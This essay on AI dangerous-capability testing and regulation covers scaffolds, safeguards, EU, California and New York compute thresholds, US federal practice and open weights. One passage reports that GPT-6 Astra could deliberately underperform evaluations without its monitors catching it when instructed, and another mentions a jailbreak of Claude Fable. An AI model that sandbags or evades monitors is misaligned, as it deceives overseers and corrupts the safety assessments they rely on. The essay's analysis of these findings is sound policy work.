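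Developers can also test a new scaffold for the same weights separately, or just mention it in an existing card. In late September 2026, OpenAI introduced "dots", agents that run continuously on GPT-6 Astra, and added an appendix about them to Astra's card. An appendix is sensible, provided OpenAI tests the agents on long tasks, where running continuously is most likely to make a difference.

Astra's cyber evaluation combined automated benchmarks with attempts by experts. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, but OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the flaws in training, so it built a second test from 20 flaws disclosed more recently. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. This is good evidence that the model wasn't just repeating published answers, but it doesn't show which stage of training gave it the skill.

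OpenAI also reported that when researchers instructed Astra to evade its monitors, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being caught. The company has not reported Astra doing this on its own initiative. The finding matters little for the cyber rating, where Astra is already at the highest level, but it matters more where OpenAI relies on a low score to conclude that an ability is absent. In those cases, the framework calls for either elicitation that overcomes deliberate underperformance or a conservative upper bound on what the model can do.

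Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, but said that ruling out this capability had become difficult and required more subjective assessments than it would like. It published a separate report on the risk of sabotage by the model so that its safety argument would not rest on those assessments alone.

Fine-tuning for a dangerous field is the clearest case for a new card, and OpenAI published one for GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* says the model was trained to find and confirm exploitable flaws. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders* (2026) reports that the model wrote working exploits for 948 Linux flaws, while GPT-5.6 Sol managed 166 in the same research harness. The harness therefore can't explain the gap, but GPT-6 Cyber has both a newer underlying model and extra security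 training, and the comparison can't separate their effects. Running Astra in the same harness, with its safeguards off, would show how much the security training added.

### Results before and after safeguards

Companies also have to choose whether to test a model with or without safeguards such as refusals and filters. In *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (March 2025), Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues argue that companies should publish both results, because either alone can mislead.

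| Model | Success at a dangerous task without safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 5% |
| B | 80% | 5% |
| C | 80% | 75% |

If a company published only the right-hand column, A and B would look equally safe. But B becomes dangerous once someone steals its weights or gets around its safeguards, so it needs much better security than A. If the company published only the middle column, B and C would look equally dangerous, although only C gives ordinary customers substantial help.

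OpenAI published some of both for Astra, but in forms that are hard to combine. Its exploit results reflect the access it gives approved defenders, not the default configuration. The 91.5% refusal rate it reported for its safeguards doesn't show how much useful help the other 8.5% of answers contained, or how often a determined user would succeed. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of getting through, at least one of ten attempts would succeed about 59% of the time. The real figure could be lower, because some requests may never work and OpenAI also monitors accounts. Running the same exploit tests in the default configuration, with testers trying to get around the safeguards, would give results directly comparable to the published ones.

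Anthropic sells the same underlying model as two products, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026). Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is generally available, while organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos.

Fable and Mythos have identical weights, so if an ablation swapped one product for the other, the whole difference in performance would come from safeguards and access. Fable has the same hacking ability as Mythos, but its customers can't readily use it. A thief who stole the weights could, because the weights would come without Fable's safeguards. Results for Fable therefore help show what the public can do with the model, while results without safeguards show how well Anthropic has to protect the weights.

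The frameworks also differ in how they treat wider deployment. If Anthropic offered Mythos to many more customers, the model would be no more capable, so its policy wouldn't require a separate analysis. Anthropic would have to track any noteworthy change in its protections, but could generally wait until its next Risk Report to report it. Under OpenAI's rules, a significant change in deployment conditions can require a new assessment even if the weights stay the same. OpenAI's rule is better for misuse, because the risk depends on how many people can use a capability as well as on the capability itself.

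### The cost of testing every change

The strongest practical objection to testing whole systems is the number of combinations. A company with five models, four scaffolds and three token budgets would have 60 combinations to test. Testing each one on 40 cyber tasks, with five attempts per task, would take 12,000 runs. AISI's long runs cost $10 on average in late 2025, and at that price the runs would cost $120,000 in total. At $168 each, the median cost of a GPT-6.2 Astra run on Zero Energy, they would cost about $2 million.

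A leading developer could afford either amount several times a year, so computation alone doesn't justify testing only new models. Expert work is harder to repeat because someone has to adapt each scaffold, read the logs and look for leaked answers, and a laboratory study can take months. Anthropic's experience with testing every three months shows that a demanding schedule can make the tests worse.

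OpenAI's framework deals with this by using two kinds of test. The company runs automated evaluations on every covered model and can add slower "deep dives", such as expert testing or laboratory studies, when it needs more evidence. OpenAI says it relies on automated tests because advances in reasoning let it improve models with less training than before, so it releases them more often. The same advances make it more important to repeat the automated tests when only the scaffold or the token budget changes.

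With a trigger based on test results, the company wouldn't have to guess which component will produce the next gain. It would rerun a short automated test whenever a notable scaffold, setting or fine-tuning method appeared, including those built by outsiders. It would begin a full assessment if the new score plus a safety margin reached the threshold. For example, with a threshold of 50% and a margin of 15 points, a model that scores 30% doesn't need a full assessment. If a new scaffold raises its score to 38%, the total is 53% and the full assessment begins, even though the weights are the same.

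The company would still need to know where the gain came from to choose its response. If the gain came from an expensive setting that only the company offers, it could restrict that setting. If it came from the company's fine-tuning service, it could screen the training data or the customers. If it came from a scaffold that anyone can write, the company would have to change the model's safeguards or limit who can use the model. It could do neither if the model's weights were already published.

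## Which component the law regulates, and which it should

Companies decide in their own safety frameworks what counts as a significant change, but a law needs a trigger that outsiders can check. The European Union, California and New York have all chosen a compute threshold, so their rules apply to a model once its training has taken a given number of arithmetic operations. They count those operations differently, but none counts the computation a model uses when it runs.

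### The European Union's threshold

The EU's AI Act classes a general-purpose model as having "systemic risk" if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain that the developer then has two weeks to notify the Commission. The developer must also test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft.

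Enforcement began on August 2, 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million. The Commission's AI Office sent developers the first formal requests for information three weeks after enforcement began, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

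Exceeding the compute threshold creates only a presumption. A developer can argue that its model isn't among the most capable, but it can't rely on its safeguards for this, because the European Commission treats safeguards as a way to manage a risk that still exists. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, and its *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) mentions scaffolding, reach and scalability as reasons why such a model might be risky. The Act can therefore cover a system that is dangerous because of its scaffold, but only after the Commission has noticed it.

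The count itself covers much more than pretraining. Developers have to include fine-tuning and the computation that generates private training data, even data they throw away. If a model writes 100 solutions and the developer trains on the best ten, all 100 count. Developers can leave out safety tests, failed experiments and the original training of a teacher model used for distillation. For many large language models, a simple formula gives a good estimate:

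C ≈ 6 × P × D

C is the number of operations, P is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. A model with 200 billion weights and 25 trillion training tokens would take 3 × 10^25 operations to train, three times the threshold.

### The one-third rule

Any further training a developer gives its own model counts as part of the same model, so the developer's duties continue however small the change. Anyone else who modifies the model becomes responsible for the result only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission treats the use of more than a third of the original training compute as an indication of such a change.

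For the model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, a third is 10^25. A modifier who can't find out or estimate how many operations the original training used instead uses a third of the legal threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations for a model with systemic risk.

| Operations used by the modifier | Share of original training | Responsible if the original compute is known? | Responsible if it is unknown? |
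|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | 0.03% | No | No |
| 9 × 10^24 | 30% | No | Yes |
| 1.1 × 10^25 | 37% | Yes | Yes |

A company that uses 9 × 10^24 operations to modify a model therefore has no duties if the original developer published its training compute, but has the full duties for a systemic-risk model if the developer kept the figure secret and nobody can estimate it. Two companies could also modify the model one after the other, using 9 × 10^24 operations each, without either becoming responsible.

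The European Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently reach these figures and describes the rule as mainly forward-looking. At the speed the Commission's guidelines estimate for Nvidia's H100 chip, 10^25 operations would take 5.6 million chip-hours, or 1,000 chips running for almost eight months. At a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, that would cost about $11 million. The skilled attacker in the gpt-oss study, who had perhaps several million dollars, would probably stay below the limit.

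*Deep Ignorance* trained its filtered models on 550 billion tokens, a third of which is about 183 billion. The filter had removed roughly 42 billion tokens from pretraining, so a modifier could fine-tune a filtered model on everything removed, four times over, and still be under the one-third limit. Those models were too small to meet the Commission's usual test for a general-purpose model, but the proportions would be the same for a larger one.

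The Commission could still argue that such a modification had significantly changed the model's systemic risk, because the one-third limit is only an indication. But its *General FAQ* says that companies that modify a model become providers only in exceptional circumstances, and the specific case it gives is exceeding that limit. A company that had used 1% would have good reason to think it was exempt.

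### What the EU Code requires of testers

Once a model is in the systemic-risk category, European rules address the rest of the system much more. Developers can show that they comply with the Act by following a voluntary code. Its safety chapter, the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), requires testers to use elicitation methods that are at least state of the art, such as fine-tuning the model and adjusting test-time compute, scaffolds and tools. Testers must match the elicitation abilities of the relevant attackers and the scaffolds and tools that customers are likely to use.

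Under the Code, evaluators should get the model version with the fewest safeguards, such as a helpful-only model, and enough compute for long runs and repeats. The Code lists at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. These requirements are more specific than Anthropic's current policy, but neither sets a token budget.

A developer can skip some of this work if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already passed. The new model must score no higher on light-weight benchmarks, and the developer must know of no other difference that would materially raise the risk. This is sensible for small updates, but a light-weight benchmark could easily miss a narrow skill that fine-tuning added, and the developer might then have no reason to look for it.

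### California and New York

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 operations. According to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), the count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. The model in the example above would be in the EU's systemic-risk category but outside California's law until further training used another 7 × 10^25 operations.

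The law is about catastrophic risk, which the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* summarises as a foreseeable and material risk that a model contributes to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, or does certain other things, such as carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human intervention. None of these outcomes depends on training compute. The legislature recognised this mismatch in *California SB 53* (2025), where it found that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and need further legislation.

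New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, originally went further. According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the first version covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million of compute, as well as any model distilled from one of them. A March 2026 amendment removed the cost test and the distillation clause. It also followed California in defining "large" developers, which have additional duties, as those with annual revenue above $500 million.

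The distillation clause addressed a gap, because a student model can gain abilities from its teacher with very little compute of its own. But it was too broad, since even a tiny model trained only to summarise emails would have counted as a frontier model if it had learned from a frontier model's outputs. New York could have limited the clause to students that match their teacher on a dangerous-capability test.

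### Federal practice in 2026

The US has no federal statute of this kind. In June 2026, an executive order called for a "voluntary framework" under which developers would give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. The order explicitly creates no licensing requirement. Just Security argues that the administration could not lawfully have created one unless an existing or new statute authorized it.

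On June 12, however, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on July 1. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) and *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress) both describe the result as a licensing system in practice. The administration reportedly finished the framework in August but did not publish it, so outsiders can't tell whether it depends on compute, test results or something else.

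The Brennan Center (2026) describes the June action as a federal ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5, the public version of Claude Mythos 5. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* says the apparent cause was Amazon's report of a jailbreak, a way to get past the model's safeguards. If so, the government was responding to a weakness in the safeguards, which had little to do with how much compute the model had used. The concern was reasonable, since a jailbroken Fable might give the public abilities that Anthropic had meant to restrict. But Transformer objects that the government acted without formal tests or agreed thresholds, so other developers couldn't tell how strong their own safeguards had to be.

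| Rule | What brings a model or company under it | How it treats later training |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 operations, or designation by the Commission | Counts the developer's own; an outsider usually needs to use more than a third of the original |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations; extra duties above $500 million in revenue | Adds it to the total |
| New York's RAISE Act | Closely follows California's definitions | No longer covers a model just because it was distilled from a frontier model |
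| US federal framework | Unpublished | Unpublished |

### The case for regulating the base model by its compute

The argument for drawing the line at training compute, and for placing most duties on whoever trains the base model, has four premises:

1. Dangerous abilities come mainly from pretraining.
2. The amount of pretraining compute is a good guide to those abilities.
3. Few organisations can afford that much compute, so regulators can watch them all.
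4. Later steps add little that the base model's developer could not have foreseen.

The half-kilobyte program for Olmo3 and the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* showed that pretraining matters a great deal. The evidence is weaker for long agent tasks, which may depend more on fine-tuning, and the origin of Claude Mythos's hacking skill is still unsettled.

Recent data from OpenAI strengthen the case for pretraining. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026) reports the pretraining loss of OpenAI's base models, which measures how badly they predict text they haven't seen, in this case the company's own code. METR's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026) calculates that the loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025, which suggests that pretraining still produces large gains. Loss on code doesn't measure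 hacking skill, but a model that predicts code better has probably learned more about how programs work.

The same result makes compute look like a worse guide to ability. METR notes that standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown. Under the power law described earlier, the part of the loss above its floor is b × C^(−β), so how fast it falls depends on how fast the logarithm of C grows. If compute had been growing fourfold a year, compute alone would have to grow by a factor of at least 4^7, or about 16,000, each year to make the loss fall seven times faster. Better algorithms and data, which a count of operations leaves out, must therefore account for much of the acceleration.

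A fixed compute threshold becomes less accurate over time for two reasons. If training became three times as efficient every year, an ability that took 10^25 operations in 2023 would take only about 4 × 10^23 in 2026, far below the EU's threshold. Meanwhile, ordinary models would exceed the threshold as developers used more compute. In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models were likely to pass the EU threshold within months. The drafters of the Code's safety chapter had assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have systemic-risk duties, according to a statement published by artificialintelligenceact.eu.

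France and Germany have pushed for a higher threshold to reduce the burden on local companies, and MLex reports that the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supports revising it. A higher threshold would exclude more of the harmless models, but also more of the dangerous, efficient ones. An official quoted by Pinsent Masons pointed to both problems and said the EU should supplement the threshold with capability benchmarks.

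Models trained with the same compute can also differ in the ability that regulators care about, as the filtered and unfiltered models in *Deep Ignorance* did. A compute threshold does not account for data filtering. The EU at least lets a developer argue that its model lacks high-impact capabilities, but that argument concerns how the model compares with the most advanced models in general, not its ability in one dangerous field.

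The EU's comparison with the most advanced models also means that its standard for "high-impact capabilities" rises as models improve. The Commission says the term does not refer to a fixed level. A model as good at hacking as Mythos Preview was in April 2026 could eventually fall short of the standard, even if the software it can attack is still in use. Thresholds in company frameworks don't have this problem because they describe what a model can do, regardless of how it compares with other models.

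Whether few organisations can afford the compute depends on the legal threshold. At the chip speed and rental price used earlier, 10^26 operations would cost about $112 million, which is close to New York's original cost test of $100 million. Reaching the EU's threshold would cost only about $11 million. Many companies could pay that, although they would also need engineers, data and several trial runs. More importantly, the cost of pretraining is no safeguard once the weights are public or stolen.

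The weakest premise is that later steps add little. In the experiments described earlier, cheap fine-tuning, better scaffolds and larger token budgets added a lot of capability. A base-model developer could foresee some of these gains by testing thoroughly, but not every scaffold that people will build over the next few years.

Together, the premises support using compute to decide which models to examine, but not to decide which are dangerous. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* similarly calls compute "a screen, not a definition of risk". Compute is an attractive screen because developers can measure it and know it before training starts. The article recommends combining compute with capability tests, checks for important changes after pretraining, and attention to how a developer releases its model, including whether it publishes the weights.

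### Compute that the count leaves out

Training compute is a useful screen only if it catches most of the dangerous cases, and the philosopher Toby Ord argued early on that test-time search would make it a much poorer one. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) distinguishes two uses of the extra computation. If customers use it after release, it isn't counted as training compute. If the developer uses it during training, the effects are less clear, ranging from renewed growth in pretraining to a cycle in which a model searches for better answers, learns from them and searches again, as AlphaGo Zero did.

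The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* takes up the claim that search after release could "derail" governance by training-compute thresholds. It cites a gain for reasoning models on certain benchmarks equivalent to a tenfold increase in training compute. If that held for dangerous tasks, a model trained with 9 × 10^24 operations, just under the EU's threshold, could perform like one trained with 9 × 10^25. Ord later softened the conclusion in the October 2025 version, *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, which says that search could "potentially undermine" these rules.

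The softer wording seems right. The EU's rules already count much of the computation in Ord's second case, because they include the computation a model uses to generate private training data. Search after release is still a gap, but it often helps strong models most, and those are more likely to be above the threshold already. A developer that has to test its model with a large token budget will also see some of what search can add. The gap is most serious for an efficient model just below the threshold, which may never get such a test.

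Ord also expected that heavy use of search would make open weights somewhat less important, since people would need a lot of computing power to benefit from them. That makes sense if each attempt at a dangerous task costs millions of dollars. But attempts in the cyber tests so far have been cheap enough that someone with a capable open model could afford a similar number of tokens.

Low-compute fine-tuning and distillation fall outside the count more directly. Supporters of compute thresholds can reply that the base model's developer remains responsible and must consider such changes in its tests. This works reasonably well for fine-tuning, as the gpt-oss study showed, but poorly for distillation, because the student may have a different base model and developer, and the teacher's developer may not know that anyone copied its outputs. Under the EU's guidelines, the student's count includes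 the compute used to generate the teacher's private answers, but none of the compute used to train the teacher.

Developers have also been giving RL a growing share of training compute. California and the EU both count RL compute, so they avoid a serious objection to laws that count only pretraining. The shift still weakens the practical case for watching pretraining in particular. A developer could pretrain a model below the compute threshold, cross it months later during RL, and by then be using a capable agent internally. The EU partly addresses this by requiring developers to estimate their total compute before the large pretraining run starts and keep monitoring it afterwards.

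### Other targets for regulation

Each main alternative avoids some of these problems. Comparing them usefully means asking who could comply with each rule and which dangerous systems it would miss.

| What the law regulates | Who can comply | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| The base model, by training compute | The developer that trains it | Efficient small models, distillation, later scaffolds and search |
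| The developer as a whole | Large companies with staff for testing and security | Small developers, foreign ones, and outsiders who modify published weights |
| The deployed system | Companies that sell a product for a stated purpose | Attackers, and models that a developer uses only internally |
| Modifications | Fine-tuning services and established companies | Private individuals with the weights, and changes too small to report |
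| Large-scale inference compute | Cloud companies and AI developers | Cheap attacks, and people with their own chips |
| Harmful use | Everyone | Offenders whom the police can't identify or reach |

Regulating the developer as a whole has the strong advantage that nobody has to decide which component is responsible. The company has to manage the risk whether it comes from pretraining, a new scaffold or an internal research agent. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed rules of this kind in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). Leading developers would have to assess risks, accept outside testing and have evaluators working inside the company. The government could block risky training. A developer would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build the next one, though Amodei opposes a general pause.

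The waiting period would cover a company's internal use of a model, which most other rules miss. A model that isn't on sale can still speed up AI research inside the company, and the danger then comes from how the company uses it. Evaluators inside the company could check whether it was observing the waiting period. But somebody would still have to decide when a model is "much stronger". A large gain should count whether it comes from a training run or a new scaffold.

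According to *AI leaders beg* (Axios, December 2026), David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that end up serving the companies they are supposed to control. The objection deserves an answer because a company like Anthropic can pay for assessments and resident evaluators more easily than a small rival can. A revenue floor like California's $500 million would exempt the smallest companies, but it wouldn't help a medium-sized rival just above the floor, and it would exempt a small company even if its model were very dangerous. Public criteria and government-paid testers would reduce the advantage of incumbents without exempting small companies that have dangerous models.

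Rules for deployed systems suit harms that occur when a product does its intended job badly. The EU takes this approach with "high-risk" systems, such as those used in employment or critical infrastructure. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) reports that the EU has postponed these rules to December 2027, and to August 2028 for safety components in certain products. It also explains that the rules depend on the purpose the provider intends for the system, including what its instructions and sales materials say. They do little about deliberate misuse, because an attacker who builds a hacking scaffold doesn't publish such materials.

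For people who modify models, a test result would be a better trigger for further duties than the use of a third of the original training compute. A company that fine-tunes a capable model on security or biology data could run a short automated test before and after. It would take on the duties if the score rose by more than a set margin or refusals largely disappeared. Companies that offer fine-tuning as a service could run the test for all their customers. The rule would still depend on honest reporting by anyone who works with downloaded weights.

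A rule based on inference compute sounds like the natural response to Ord, but the amounts involved are too small for it to detect individual attacks. Running a model takes roughly two operations per active weight for each token. For a hypothetical model with 200 billion active weights, the 73.1 million tokens of the median Zero Energy run would take about:

2 × 200 billion × 73.1 million ≈ 3 × 10^19 operations

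That is less than 1/300,000 of the EU's training threshold. A limit low enough to cover such a run would also cover many programmers who use coding agents. Reporting by cloud companies makes more sense for activity that needs a huge amount of inference, such as running thousands of AI researchers at once or attacking many targets in parallel.

Laws against hacking and weapons development apply regardless of which component the offender relied on. They are necessary, but they mostly take effect after the harm is done and do little to stop a foreign government or someone who doesn't expect to be caught.

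I think the law should rely less on compute and more on test results. Legislators could lower the compute threshold and require only a short dangerous-capability test for models above it, run with a good scaffold and a generous token budget. Training a model with 10^24 operations would cost about $1.1 million on the earlier assumptions. A test with 40 tasks and five attempts at each would cost about $2,000 at the $10 average of AISI's long cyber runs, plus the experts' time. Models that scored near a danger threshold would then face the demanding rules, however little compute they had used. The developer would repeat the test when someone built a notably better scaffold. But companies could dispute a test score much more easily than a count of operations, so a public body would need the authority and staff to settle those disputes.

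### When the weights are public

None of these rules works as well for open-weight models, because a developer can't withdraw published weights as Anthropic withdrew its two models in June. The EU requires developers of models with systemic risk, including open ones, to manage risks throughout a model's life, but it can't make them control copies that others have downloaded.

The US framework excludes open models, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). Joseph Hoefer, who works on AI at the consultancy Monument Advocacy, told Axios that the framework was never suited to Chinese models such as Kimi K3 or Qwen. It relies on developers' cooperation, and the US government has little influence over those in China.

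The omission already matters. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, judges that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 has reached the capability level of Claude Mythos. Lambert had argued that releasing Mythos openly in April would have been more or less fine, because little seemed to change in the month after GLM-5.3's release. A wave of critical software flaws in October made Lambert more nervous about that view, but not ready to abandon it. Lambert also notes that finding a flaw is only one step in an attack. The harm so far doesn't settle how strict the rules should be, especially since defenders use the same models to find and fix flaws.

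The EU has one way to deal with uncooperative foreign developers. If a developer clearly excludes the EU market, a company that builds the model into a product and sells it there becomes responsible for the model itself. This gives the Commission someone to regulate, but the company may know little about how the model was trained and have no way to change what others do with the weights. The rule also has no effect on an attacker who downloads the model and sells nothing.

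For open-weight models, the decision to publish has to be the main point of control. Before that decision, a regulator could require the developer to fine-tune the model for dangerous tasks, run it with the best scaffolds and largest compute budgets available, and leave a larger safety margin for later improvements than a closed model would need. A government with no authority over the developer can still test the weights as soon as they are published and help the owners of important software repair the flaws that the model finds.
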